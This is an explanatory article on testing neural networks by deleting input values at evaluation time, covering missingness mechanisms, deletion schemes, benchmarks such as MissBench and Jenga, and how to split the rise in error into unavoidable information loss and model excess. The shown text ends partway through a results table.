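# Testing Neural Networks with Extra Missing Data at Evaluation Time

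## What is tested when values are removed at test time?

A predictive model computes an output, such as a patient's risk of dying or tomorrow's electricity demand, from a fixed list of inputs. Some of those inputs are often missing, for example, because a sensor loses power or a doctor never orders the blood test. Testers can imitate this by deleting known values from records and comparing the model's performance before and after. If they delete more than was missing in the training data, they can measure how performance falls when records are less complete than any the model was trained on. Such tests are common in work on neural networks for medicine and sensor data, where incomplete records are normal.

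Abdelhack, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modulation Layer to Increase Neural Network Robustness Against Data Quality Issues*, ran tests of this kind on networks that predict complications of surgery. One network uses fifteen measurements made before an operation at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, including blood pressure, glucose and liver enzymes, to estimate the chance that the patient will die within 30 days. It learned from records that were already missing some values. Of 67,961 patients, about 1% lack a heart rate, a fifth lack a glucose reading, and two thirds lack the liver tests.

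Suppose a smaller hospital adopts the model, but its laboratory does not run four or five of the fifteen tests. Abdelhack and colleagues had this kind of transfer in mind. They deleted 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the test values at random, and also removed between one and five whole variables for every patient in the test set. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and Shi say that differences in what hospitals leave out are why a standard statistical guarantee on predictions fails when a model moves between hospitals.

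### Inputs, masks and gaps

A complete record is x = (x₁, …, x_d), with one entry per input. The mask m is a list of the same length, with a 1 where a value is present and a 0 where it is missing. Papers differ on this convention, and confusing the two versions can ruin a comparison. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines the mask this way in the text, but its software stores the opposite. R = 1 means a missing value in *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) but an observed one in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025).

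Natural missingness refers to gaps that were already in the data, where the true values are unknown. Testers create injected missingness by deleting observed values. They apply a second mask in addition to the one marking natural gaps, and a value remains only where both masks are 1.

Injection deletes values from the same patients' records, so only the gaps change. Comparing records that naturally have few gaps with records that have many means comparing different patients. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026), the model's AUROC (a measure explained below, where higher is better) was 0.819 on records with at least 80% of the values missing and 0.730 on records with 50–80% missing. Deterioration was also more than twice as common in the emptier group, 4.4% against 2.0%, so the comparison mixes the effect of the gaps with the effect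 of being sicker.

The missing rate is the share of input values that are missing, and it depends on which values go into the count. *Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation* (2026), a simulation study of adults with sore throats, has a stress test at a 30% rate. That figure applies to nine of the twelve inputs, because age, duration of illness and cough are always present; over all twelve the rate is 22.5%. Natural gaps open a wider difference. If a share p is already missing and the tester deletes a share q of what is left, the total is

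p + (1 − p)q.

In the surgical mortality data, p averages about 36% across the fifteen inputs, so "20% removed" means that almost half of the values are missing, and "80% removed" means that about 87% are. The 80% has to be a share of the values still present, since only 64% of the cells hold one. In short time series, rounding can also change the percentage removed. Zhao and colleagues round the number of deleted points down, so a series of 24 points at a nominal 5% loses one point, or 4.2%. They record both the nominal and actual percentages.

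Most networks cannot compute with a missing value, so something must replace it. Imputation replaces it with an estimate before prediction. Tsvetanova and colleagues describe the usual types: mean imputation uses the average of the observed values, regression imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other values, and multiple imputation draws several plausible values and pools the results. A placeholder is a fixed value, such as zero or the training mean. The categories overlap because the mean is both an estimate and a constant, and zero is the mean of inputs rescaled to average zero.

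A missing indicator is an extra input that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it is present. *MIRRAMS* (Lee, Kang and Kim, 2025) lists how several networks for tabular data handle missing values: FT-Transformer fills missing numerical values with the mean, TabPFN fills them with zero, and SAINT adds indicators along with a learned code for "missing". The indicator matters most when the placeholder is also a possible real value. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, while public health data put the region's true share between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many had presumably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider's data did not distinguish their missing records from a "no".

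### Why values go missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted the causes of missing data into three classes by what affects the probability that a value is missing. Stef van Buuren illustrates them with a weighing scale in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. Below, X is the complete data, M is the mask, and X_obs is the part of the data that M leaves visible.

If the scale's batteries run out, some readings vanish by bad luck, whatever was on the scale. Such data are missing completely at random (MCAR), and the probability of any mask is the same for all data:

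P(M | X) = P(M).

A scale may also fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. If someone wrote down the surface, and the failures are haphazard within each kind of surface, then the data are missing at random (MAR). The name is unfortunate, because the gaps do follow a pattern; the point is that the observed values account for it:

P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs).

Finally, the scale may fail more often under heavy objects. The chance of a gap then depends on the very weight that nobody recorded, and the data are missing not at random (MNAR):

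P(M | X) ≠ P(M | X_obs).

Arif Khan and colleagues give a social example of MNAR in which low-paid job applicants leave the salary box empty, hoping for a better offer, and nothing else on the form explains their low pay.

Testers who remove values themselves know whether the gaps are MCAR, MAR or MNAR because they chose the class, but the class of natural gaps is usually a guess because the values needed to determine it are missing. The sore-throat simulation tests all three classes at the same 30% rate. Its MCAR gaps don't depend on any values, its MAR gaps depend only on the three inputs that are always present, and its MNAR gaps are more likely when a finding is positive.

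Rubin was concerned with drawing inferences from incomplete data, but in prediction a missing value can itself be evidence about the outcome. In *Prediction with Missing Data*, Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) studied 678 accident victims at a trauma centre in Bordeaux. The entry for low blood oxygen was missing for 32.7% of the patients with severe injuries and 13.7% of the rest. A model with a missing indicator for that entry can use a missing value as evidence of severe injury, which improves its predictions as long as missing values remain associated with severe injury in the same way.

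### Four ways to arrange training and testing

Gaps can occur in the training data, the test data or both, and a fall in performance means different things in each arrangement.

The cleanest design is to train on complete data and test on incomplete data. Zhao and colleagues kept the training portion of 64 time-series datasets whole and masked between 5% and 30% of the points in the validation and test series. Abdelhack and colleagues did something similar with 569 records of breast tumours. This design tests how a model trained on a carefully curated dataset performs when values are missing for the first time.

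In a matched-gap design, the training and test data have the same rate of missing values, from the same causes. Like most ordinary benchmarks, it estimates how well the model will do if nothing changes. Even this estimate is easy to get wrong. Tsvetanova and colleagues found that when a clinical model will have to accept missing values in use, its developers must impute in the same way during development and validation, and that commonly used mixtures of methods give biased estimates of performance. Since a matched-gap design involves no extra missing data, it serves here only as a comparison for the other three arrangements, which are the main subject.

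An added-gap design starts from training data with natural gaps and deletes more values at test time, as with the surgical network, to find out how much more can go missing before the model stops being useful. Random deletion changes why values are missing as well as how many are missing. In hospital records, a missing liver test often means that a doctor saw no need for one, but after random deletion many of the blanks mean nothing. If a network uses missing indicators, some of its drop in performance may come from the indicators losing their meaning, which a plot of the results will not reveal.

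A changed-cause design deliberately changes why values are missing, sometimes without changing how many are missing, to test whether a model depends on the reasons for the gaps in its training data. These reasons also change in practice. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of nurses whose managers start requiring them to tick a box for every routine check, after which an empty box no longer carries information about the patient. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, point to MRI scans, which become more common as they get cheaper, so that having one no longer distinguishes the same patients. A change can also create more gaps. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) notes that a data-collection rule may lapse, so an input that was always present in training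 may then be missing.

Zhou and colleagues gave the name missingness shift to cases where the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X, Y), stays the same but the process that produces the mask differs between training and use. The difference can be in how often values are missing or in why they are missing. Rockenschaub and colleagues proved that the effect of the shift depends on Rubin's classes. If the gaps are MCAR or MAR both before and after the shift, the best possible prediction from a given set of observed values stays the same. If they are MNAR before or after it, that prediction may change, and a model that was ideal in training can be wrong in use, even for a pattern of gaps that appeared many times in the training data.

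A model can still do badly when the ideal prediction has not changed. In one experiment, *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) trains networks on data with MCAR gaps and tests them on data with MAR gaps at corresponding rates. NeuMiss, an architecture designed for incomplete inputs, had a distance from the optimal error of 656 with 10% of the values missing and 853 with 90% missing. Arif Khan and colleagues built a larger grid of ten scenarios, six of which use one of Rubin's mechanisms for training and another for testing.

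### Measuring the fall

The simplest measure for yes-or-no predictions is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. It is nearly useless for rare outcomes. For example, 2.3% of the surgical patients died, so a model that predicts survival for everybody is 97.7% accurate. The F1 score avoids this problem. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the model flags), so it is low if either is low.

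Accuracy and F1 require a cut-off that turns a risk score into a yes or a no. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. Its chance level is the share of positive cases, which is about 0.023 for the surgical deaths and 0.627 for the breast tumour records, so the same AUPRC can be excellent on one dataset and poor on another.

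For numerical predictions, root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. It has the same units as the outcome and weights large errors heavily. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to models that predict a whole probability distribution. It is the squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value, integrated over all possible values. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS equals the absolute error. Lower is better for both.

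A degradation curve is any of these measures plotted against the amount of input removed. *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026) gives results on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, as the share of missing modalities rises. A modality is a whole type of input, such as clinical notes. For a method named PRIME the figures, on a scale of 0 to 100, are:

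| Modalities missing | AUROC | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 91.5 | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| 75% | 91.3 | 65.6 | 57.4 |
| 90% | 91.2 | 65.1 | 56.9 |

AUROC fell by only 0.3 points, while F1 fell by 2.6. The curve begins at 56% missing data, so it does not show how lower rates affect performance. The results are a stress test only if the same trained network produced all three rows. If a separate network was trained at each row's missing rate, they are matched-gap results, which measure how well a network can do when it has had the chance to adapt to the missing data.

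## How are the extra missing values chosen and inserted?

In a stress test with injected gaps, the model stays fixed and only the test records change. The procedure is:

1. Fit the scaling, any imputation method and the network on the training data, then freeze them all.
2. Score the model on the test records as they stand. This gives the starting point of the degradation curve.
3. Copy the test inputs and draw an injected mask at a deletion rate q, noting the random seed.
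4. Multiply the injected mask by the natural mask, cell by cell, and blank every cell where the product is 0.
5. Run the blanked records through whatever the model normally does with gaps (imputation, placeholders, missing indicators) and compute its predictions.
6. Score the predictions against the true outcomes, which stay complete.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with fresh masks, average the scores, and go on to the next rate.

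Step 1 is easy to get wrong because preprocessing can leak information between the training and test data. Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, split each dataset before inserting gaps separately into the training, validation and test parts. They computed means and medians from the training part alone. One of their imputation methods, TabImpute, instead fills each part without using the training data, in chunks of at most 64 rows, so its estimate for one record can depend on which other test records are in the same chunk.

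Step 5 can fail outright. When Abdelhack and colleagues removed whole variables from the surgical records, the imputation method missForest produced no output. A tester should report this failure, since a hospital that doesn't run the blood test could have the same problem.

The repeats in step 7 are needed because two masks with the same rate delete different cells and give different scores. The number of deleted cells can also vary. If the tester deletes each of 1,000 values with probability 20%, the count averages 200 with a standard deviation of about 13. Zhao and colleagues avoid this variation in the count by deleting a fixed number of points from every series. They also fix the seeds so that all three classifiers receive the same masked series.

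### Counting the gaps

Take a test table with 1,000 cells, 300 of them naturally missing. Deleting 20% of the remaining 700 values removes 140, which brings the total to 440 cells, or 44%. Deleting a further 20% of all cells removes 200 values and brings the total to 50%. Both testers could write "20% removed", but the second one has deleted 29% of what the model had left. The two totals are p + (1 − p)q and p + q, and they move apart as natural missingness grows:

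| Naturally missing | After deleting 20% of remaining values | After deleting a further 20% of all cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 44% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 84% | 100% |

The last row describes a realistic case. *TSI-Bench* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of methods for filling gaps in time series, uses 12,000 intensive-care records in which 80% of the values are missing.

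Drawing a mask over the whole table gives the same total as the first procedure, although it looks like the second. *mcar_mask_generator* (Olsen, 2025) documents a generator for the R package shapr that masks every cell independently with the same probability and keeps already missing cells masked. At 20%, it picks about 200 of the 1,000 cells, but about 60 of those were already blank, so the total comes to 44%. It helps to report the injected gaps separately, as the example code on the R-miss-tastic website does.

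A single total also hides differences between inputs. In the surgical data, deleting 20% of the remaining values takes heart rate from 1% missing to about 21%, but the liver tests only from 67% to 74%. Uniform deletion therefore removes the most values from the inputs that were most complete in training, and the network has had the least training in predicting without them.

### Which values to delete

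The deletion schemes are easier to compare on a small made-up table:

| Patient | Heart rate | Glucose | Sodium | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 95 | 140 | no |
| B | 88 | 210 | missing | yes |
| C | 64 | 110 | 138 | no |
| D | 110 | 180 | 142 | yes |

Below, xᵢⱼ is the value of input j for patient i. Papers code their masks in opposite ways, so the rules are written in terms of deleting a value.

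| Scheme | Rule for deleting xᵢⱼ | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform deletion | Probability μ for every cell | A's sodium, C's heart rate and D's glucose go |
| Whole records | With probability μ, delete all of record i | All of C's inputs go |
| Feature removal | Delete a chosen input j for every i | Everyone's heart rate goes |
| Feature importance | As above, taking the inputs most correlated with the outcome first | Everyone's glucose goes |
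| High values | Delete if xᵢⱼ is at or above the column's 75th percentile | D's heart rate, B's glucose and D's sodium go |
| Label-related | Higher probability for inputs or values that predict the outcome | B's and D's glucose go |
| Time block | Delete k consecutive time steps from a random start s | Six hours of one patient's readings go |
| Copied mask | Delete if another record, the donor, lacks input j | D's sodium goes, with B as donor |

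*Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues, 2026) defines several of these exactly. It studies graph neural networks, which classify each point in a network, such as one sensor among many, using its own inputs and those of its neighbours. Deleting all of a point's inputs makes sense there because the neighbours' values remain. In an ordinary table, a model with no inputs for a patient can do no better than predict the average risk.

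Their label-dependent scheme, LD-MCAR, deletes more from the columns that are more informative about the outcome Y:

P(delete xᵢⱼ) = ρ · I(Xⱼ; Y).

I(Xⱼ; Y) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing input j reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the overall rate. Suppose three inputs have mutual information of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With ρ = 0.6, the scheme deletes 18%, 9% and 3% of their values, or 10% overall. The gaps are still MCAR because every patient has the same chance of losing the value within a column. As the formula stands, the scheme can delete at most about 17% of this table, when ρ = 1.

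The feature-dependent scheme, FD-MNAR, makes high values more likely to go:

P(delete xᵢⱼ) = μ_hi if xᵢⱼ ≥ qⱼ, and μ_lo otherwise,

where qⱼ is a chosen quantile of column j and μ_hi is larger than μ_lo. If qⱼ is the 75th percentile, then μ_hi = 75% and μ_lo = 15% give an overall rate of 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 15% = 30%. Abdelhack and colleagues used the extreme version, in which μ_hi is 1 and μ_lo is 0. They deleted the highest 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each variable's values and nothing else.

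The class-dependent scheme, CD-MNAR, uses the outcome itself. Ferrini and colleagues imagine heart-attack patients who are less willing to say that they smoke. For each class c they train a decision tree to separate that class from the rest, and collect the conditions on the branches that lead to a prediction of c. In the small table, the condition for death might be glucose above 145. Then

P(delete xᵢⱼ | Yᵢ = c) = μ_hi if xᵢⱼ meets one of the conditions for c, and μ_lo otherwise.

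B's and D's glucose readings would be likely to go, since both patients died and both readings are above 145.

Feature removal requires choosing which inputs to remove and in what order. In *TabFSBench*, a benchmark built around missing columns, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) remove inputs in four ways: one at a time, most relevant first, least relevant first, and at random. For random removal, they average over every subset of a given size, up to 10,000 subsets. With 15 inputs, as in the surgical data, this covers every combination, because there are at most 6,435 subsets of any one size. They rank relevance by Pearson correlation, which measures only straight-line relationships, so an input that matters at both extremes could rank low. They compared Pearson correlation with three other measures of importance and judged that the choice did not affect their conclusions.

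In time series, the arrangement of the gaps matters as well as their number. Zhao and colleagues compare isolated points with blocks of equal total length, and let a block that runs off the end of a series continue at its beginning. The deleted set is

{(s + j) mod T : j = 0, …, k − 1},

where T is the length of the series, k is the number of deleted points and s is a random start. With T = 24, k = 6 and s = 21, the block covers hours 21, 22, 23, 0, 1 and 2. The wrap-around looks odd, but it gives every hour the same 25% chance of deletion. Without it there are only 19 possible starts, and hour 0 goes missing for just one of them (5%), while an hour in the middle goes missing for six (32%). A comparison with random points would then also be a comparison of the edges of the series with its middle.

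*LSCD (2025)*, a paper on filling gaps in time series, calls these runs "sequence" gaps and uses "block" for a rectangle that spans several time steps and several variables. Rectangles make the rate hard to control. Settings of 10%, 50% and 90% produced actual rates of 18.8%, 56.4% and 71.9%. The paper attributes the differences to overlapping blocks and constraints on the features.

Copied masks preserve real combinations of missing values. If a laboratory runs sodium and potassium together, the two usually go missing together, and uniform deletion almost never reproduces that. The R package missCompare's *Missing data spike-in in MCAR pattern* applies the original dataset's missingness patterns to a simulated complete table, by default leaving out patterns that occur in fewer than ten records. R-miss-tastic's generator similarly accepts a list of patterns and their frequencies. If an input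 is missing in 30% of records, adding a random donor's mask to each record raises that to 51%, so a tester who wants more has to copy several masks or choose donors with more missing values. Copying a mask also doesn't copy the reasons for its gaps, so with a randomly chosen donor, a copied gap carries no more information about the patient who receives it than a random deletion would.

All of these schemes draw masks by a rule fixed in advance. *Context-Adaptive Inference (2026)* instead defines a robustness score as the largest rise in error over a family of shifts, so computing it requires searching for the worst shift.

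### The eleven patterns in MissBench

MissBench is the widest ready-made collection of missing-data patterns among these sources. Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *One Pipeline, Many Transformers*, built it to compare imputation methods on 42 small, complete datasets by measuring how close the imputed values come to the deleted ones. It doesn't score predictions, but a tester can use its masks to do so.

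| Pattern | How it chooses values |
|---|---|
| MCAR | Every value has a 40% chance of deletion |
| Col-MAR | Values in some columns decide what goes missing in others |
| Self-MNAR | The chance rises or falls with the value itself, along an S-shaped curve |
| Censor-MNAR | Either the lowest or the highest quarter of a column goes |
| Pol-MNAR | The middle half of a column goes, as when people with moderate opinions skip a survey |
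| Soft-Pol-MNAR | A gradual version of Pol-MNAR |
| Latent-MNAR | Hidden traits of each row and column set the chance |
| Clust-MNAR | Rows and columns belong to groups, each with its own effect on the chance |
| Phase-MNAR | Cheap inputs are always present; a score computed from them decides whether a record has the expensive ones |
| NN-MNAR | A randomly built neural network turns a set of values into a chance |
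| Block-MNAR | Random chances of deletion on a grid of ten row blocks by ten column blocks |

At least three of the nine patterns labeled MNAR are not MNAR. Phase-MNAR depends only on the cheap inputs, which are always present, so it is MAR by Rubin's definition. Latent-MNAR and Clust-MNAR are MCAR, though less even than uniform deletion, because the generator draws the hidden traits and group effects at random, independently of the data. The results are consistent with this. The imputation error of Feitelberg and colleagues' main model was 0.82 under plain MCAR and 0.87 under both Latent-MNAR and Clust-MNAR, compared with 2.18 under Self-MNAR and 4.18 under Censor-MNAR.

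The text describes Soft-Pol-MNAR as deleting values near the median, but the printed formula gives the highest chance of deletion to the values farthest from it. Salvador and colleagues, who generated some of their masks with the same software, describe the software's polarization pattern as removing values below the 25th percentile, which matches neither account. Anyone reusing these patterns should plot the deleted values to check what each pattern removes.

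The patterns also remove different amounts of data. Feitelberg and colleagues say they can control the missing rate precisely only for MCAR. With their settings, Censor-MNAR removes a quarter of a column and Pol-MNAR removes half, so a difference in scores between these two may come from the missing rate as much as from the cause of the missingness.

### What a gap can reveal

Deleting only high values still leaves information about them in the data. If the tester deletes the top quarter of glucose readings, every injected gap belongs to a patient with high glucose. A model that uses this rule can't recover the exact number but can still infer that the reading was high, which may be most of the information relevant to its prediction. The milder FD-MNAR example above also reveals information, because high readings make up 25% of all values but 62.5% of the deleted ones (0.1875 ÷ 0.30). Under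 uniform deletion, they would make up 25% of both. When the tester deletes only the highest values, each gap reveals less as the deletion rate rises. If the top 20% are deleted, a gap places the reading in the top fifth, but if the top 80% are deleted, it only rules out the bottom fifth.

Abdelhack and colleagues simulated 1,000 records with two inputs and removed x₁ whenever x₂ was above 0.5. The outcome was always 1 in those records, so the fact that x₁ was missing was enough to predict it. The network received missing indicators and learned one rule for records with x₁ and another for records without it.

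Whether a frozen model can use the leak depends on its training data. For their tumour and dementia datasets, Abdelhack and colleagues deleted the highest quarter of each variable's values from the training records, then tested on records with high values deleted. A missing value meant much the same thing in training and testing, so a network with missing indicators could use it. The surgical network was trained on naturally missing values, which are missing for other reasons. Although the deletion rule is the same, the tumour and dementia tests partly measure how well a network exploits informative missing values, while the surgical test measures how badly an unfamiliar kind of missing value misleads it.

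Class-dependent deletion (CD-MNAR) can leak the outcome directly, because the tester uses the true outcome to decide which values to delete. Ferrini and colleagues prove that deleting values can't add information about the outcome as long as the mask depends on the outcome only through the inputs, but CD-MNAR doesn't meet that condition. In principle, a model trained on data with such gaps could predict better with them than with complete data.

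### What goes into the gap

The score also depends on which values fill the gaps. In *JENGA*, Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2021) describe a case from industry in which an engineer replaced customers' missing ages with zero, the default value in many programming languages, and the model then treated those customers as toddlers.

The same zero can be harmless if it is inserted after the data are rescaled. Suppose the average age is 50, with a standard deviation of 15. A zero inserted before rescaling becomes (0 − 50)/15 ≈ −3.3, an extreme value that may never have appeared in the training data, whereas a zero inserted after rescaling represents an age of 50. Abdelhack and colleagues filled gaps with zeros after rescaling in their simulation.

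In a linear model where input j has weight wⱼ, replacing xⱼ with a placeholder c changes the output by wⱼ(c − xⱼ). Under uniform deletion, the average change is wⱼ times the difference between c and the column mean. If c is the mean, the average change is zero, although individual predictions still move up or down. Any other placeholder shifts the affected predictions in one direction on average, so part of the measured drop in performance comes from the tester's choice of c. When only high values are deleted, even the mean causes a shift. Patient B's glucose of 210 would become about 149, the average in the small table, which makes a patient who died look healthier. Neural networks are not linear and can react to placeholders less predictably.

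Cheng and colleagues filled every removed numerical input with its training mean, and every removed category with the most common one. They rejected zero because it would add an artificial shift to the data. Using one filling method for all models makes the comparison even, but the test then doesn't measure how well a model handles missing values by itself. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, can do this, but not if the tester has already filled them in. Someone choosing between finished systems should let each one handle missing values in its own way.

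Ferrini and colleagues fill gaps with zeros too, but add an indicator for every input that shows whether it is missing. They call this "zero-filling" rather than imputation, because they don't intend the zeros as estimates. Ideally the network learns to ignore the zero whenever the indicator is on. It can learn this only for inputs that were sometimes missing in training.

### Automating the test with Jenga

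Jenga is an open-source Python library by Schelter and colleagues that runs most of this procedure. The user supplies a task (a dataset, a model and a performance measure) and a list of corruptions. An evaluator then corrupts a copy of the test data, records the model's score, and repeats this as many times as the user asks. In the published example, a few lines of code delete 5% of the ages in an income dataset completely at random, do this ten times, and print the score on the clean data next to the ten scores on corrupted data.

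Each corruption applies to a chosen fraction of the rows in one column, so "5%" here means 5% of the ages, not of the whole table. The user can choose MCAR, MAR or MNAR gaps. Jenga can also select values by prediction difficulty, measured by the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, which is highest when the model is least certain. This selection depends on the model, so two models tested this way will generally have values removed from different records, and their scores are not directly comparable. Other corruptions swap values between columns, multiply them by 10, 100 or 1,000, add noise, or garble characters in text.

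Schelter and colleagues demonstrated the library on a logistic regression that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained it on complete data, then deleted 1%, 10%, 50% or 99% of one of four inputs under each of Rubin's three classes of missing data. They filled the gaps with a placeholder symbol, the most common category, or the output of a neural network trained to impute. They repeated each combination ten times, which gave 1,440 scores. Deleting marital status hurt performance the most, and deleting a person's type of employer made almost no difference. No filling method was best in every case. The placeholder was often good enough, but the trained imputer helped in some cases, such as when most of the education entries were missing.

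Jenga's second evaluator tests the checks on a model's input data. Many companies check incoming data against a schema, a list of rules such as "this column must have no missing values". Jenga applies random corruptions and records whether the schema raises an alarm and whether the model's performance falls. Schelter and colleagues ran 250 corruptions of all types on a model that predicts which video-game reviews readers find helpful, and counted a corruption as harmful if performance dropped by more than 3%. The schema caught 88 harmful corruptions, raised 39 false alarms and correctly passed 75 harmless ones. The other 48 were harmful but raised no alarm, including one with 80% of the review texts missing.

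## How much of the loss could no model avoid?

Deleting a glucose reading can make a prediction worse for two reasons. The reading may have contained information found nowhere else in the record, which no model can recover. The model may also use the remaining inputs badly, in which case a better model would lose less. A degradation curve shows only the sum of these effects.

Separating them requires a standard of comparison, the best possible predictor. For a numerical outcome and squared error, it predicts the average outcome among all records with the same observed values and the same mask:

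f*(x_obs, m) = E[Y | X_obs = x_obs, M = m].

Statisticians call f* the Bayes predictor. It still makes errors, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the same formula gives the probability of a yes. *A primer on linear classification with missing data* (2024) explains that the most accurate classifier then picks the more likely answer for each mask and set of observed values.

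### Splitting the rise in error

Write L(f) for the average squared error of a model f, and L* for that of f*. Expanding the square gives

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − f*)²] + E[(f* − f)²] + 2E[(Y − f*)(f* − f)].

The last term is zero because, among records with the same observed values and mask, f* − f is constant and Y − f* averages zero. So L(f) = L* + D(f), where D(f) = E[(f* − f)²] is the excess loss, the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the best ones.

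Let the subscript 0 stand for the test data before deletion and 1 for the data after it. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the identity

L₁(f) − L₀(f) = (L₁* − L₀*) + (D₁(f) − D₀(f)),

or, in words, rise in error = information loss + change in excess loss. The same split works for other measures of error, since it only adds and subtracts the best achievable score, but the excess is then no longer an average squared distance.

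The change in excess can be negative, because a network that has learned to rely on a useless, noisy input moves closer to the best predictor when that input is missing. Information loss can be negative only if the pattern of missing values provides information about the outcome, as it can under class-dependent deletion (CD-MNAR).

### An example with two inputs

Let y = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.8. A model trained on complete data learns this sum exactly and has no error. The tester then removes x₂ from every record.

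The correlation means that x₂ = 0.8x₁ + e, where e is independent of x₁ and has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Substituting gives y = 1.8x₁ + e. The best prediction from x₁ alone is therefore 1.8x₁, with a squared error of 0.36. No model can do better, so 0.36 is the information loss.

Now suppose the model fills the gap with the mean of x₂, which is 0. It then predicts x₁ and misses by x₂, so its average squared error is 1.0. The excess is 1.0 − 0.36 = 0.64, which equals the average of (1.8x₁ − x₁)², in agreement with the identity. This excess arises because the model still uses a coefficient of 1 for x₁, when the best coefficient is now 1.8 because x₁ also helps predict the missing x₂.

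If the correlation is 0, x₁ contains no information about x₂. The best prediction is then x₁, with an error of 1.0. Filling with the mean gives the same prediction, so the excess is 0.

| Correlation | Best prediction | Information loss | Excess after mean filling | Total rise | Error of always predicting the mean of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8x₁ | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 0 | x₁ | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
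| −0.8 | 0.2x₁ | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

For a correlation r, the information loss is 1 − r² and the excess is r², so the total rise is 1.0 in every row. A tester who sees only the scores therefore can't tell a model that is doing as well as possible from one that could avoid almost two thirds of its error. In the last row, the model would do better by ignoring its inputs and predicting the mean.

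*Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) gives a matching result for a linear model with one input. If the input is missing completely at random, filling with its mean is optimal. If only the highest values go missing, the best filler is their average, which is about 1.27 for the top quarter of a standard normal input.

### One best predictor for each mask

The two-input example has four possible masks, each with its own best predictor. The best predictor is x₁ + x₂ when both inputs are present, 1.8 times the present input when only one is, and 0 when neither is. A model with d inputs has 2ᵈ possible masks, so the surgical network, with fifteen inputs, has 32,768.

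Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2020), in *NeuMiss networks*, worked out the best predictor exactly for one family of cases. The outcome is a linear function of the complete inputs plus noise, and the inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. If the gaps are MCAR or MAR, then

f* = β₀ + β_obs · x_obs + β_mis · [μ_mis + Σ_mis,obs Σ_obs⁻¹ (x_obs − μ_obs)].

The expression in square brackets is the expected value of the missing inputs given the observed ones. The best predictor fills in the missing inputs with these expected values, then applies the coefficients it would use on complete data. In the example, both coefficients are 1, the means are 0, Σ_mis,obs is 0.8 and Σ_obs is 1, so the formula gives x₁ + 0.8x₁. The inverse Σ_obs⁻¹ is the difficult part, because each mask leaves a different part of Σ to invert and no simple rule relates the different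 inverses.

Le Morvan and colleagues also solved a case of MNAR gaps, in which the chance that an input is missing follows a bell curve around some value c. Suppose that for x₂ the curve is centered at c = 2 and has a variance of 0.36. Given x₁, the best estimate of a missing x₂ is then halfway between 2 and the usual 0.8x₁. The best prediction of y becomes 1.4x₁ + 1, and its error on records with a gap is 0.18 instead of 0.36, because x₂ is more likely to be near 2 when it is missing.

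Outside the Gaussian case, the best predictor can change from linear to nonlinear when an input is missing. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) gives the example y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ plus noise, with x₃ = x₂eˣ¹. On complete data the best predictor is linear, but without x₃ it is x₁ + x₂ + x₂eˣ¹, which is nonlinear. The information loss is zero because x₁ and x₂ determine x₃, but a linear model can't recover x₃ from them, so its entire rise in error is excess.

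The NeuMiss network approximates the whole set of predictors with one set of weights by multiplying by the mask between layers. Le Morvan and colleagues simulated their data, so they could measure how far NeuMiss fell short of the best achievable R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. With ten inputs, 100,000 records and half of the values missing completely at random, NeuMiss came within 1%. For one kind of MNAR missingness, they had no formula for the best predictor, so they compared scores against the best score of any method they tested.

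*Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* applies the same kind of scoring to a stress test. One simulation, with 50 inputs and MAR gaps, trains NeuMiss on data with a missing rate of 50% and tests it at rates from 10% to 90%. These rates apply to only 45 of the inputs, because the other five are always present, and a fifth of the records in each set have a different rate. The errors below are RMSE, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

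| Missing rate at test | Best possible error | Excess of NeuMiss | Total error of NeuMiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 905 | 714 | 1,619 |
| 30% | 1,109 | 523 | 1,632 |
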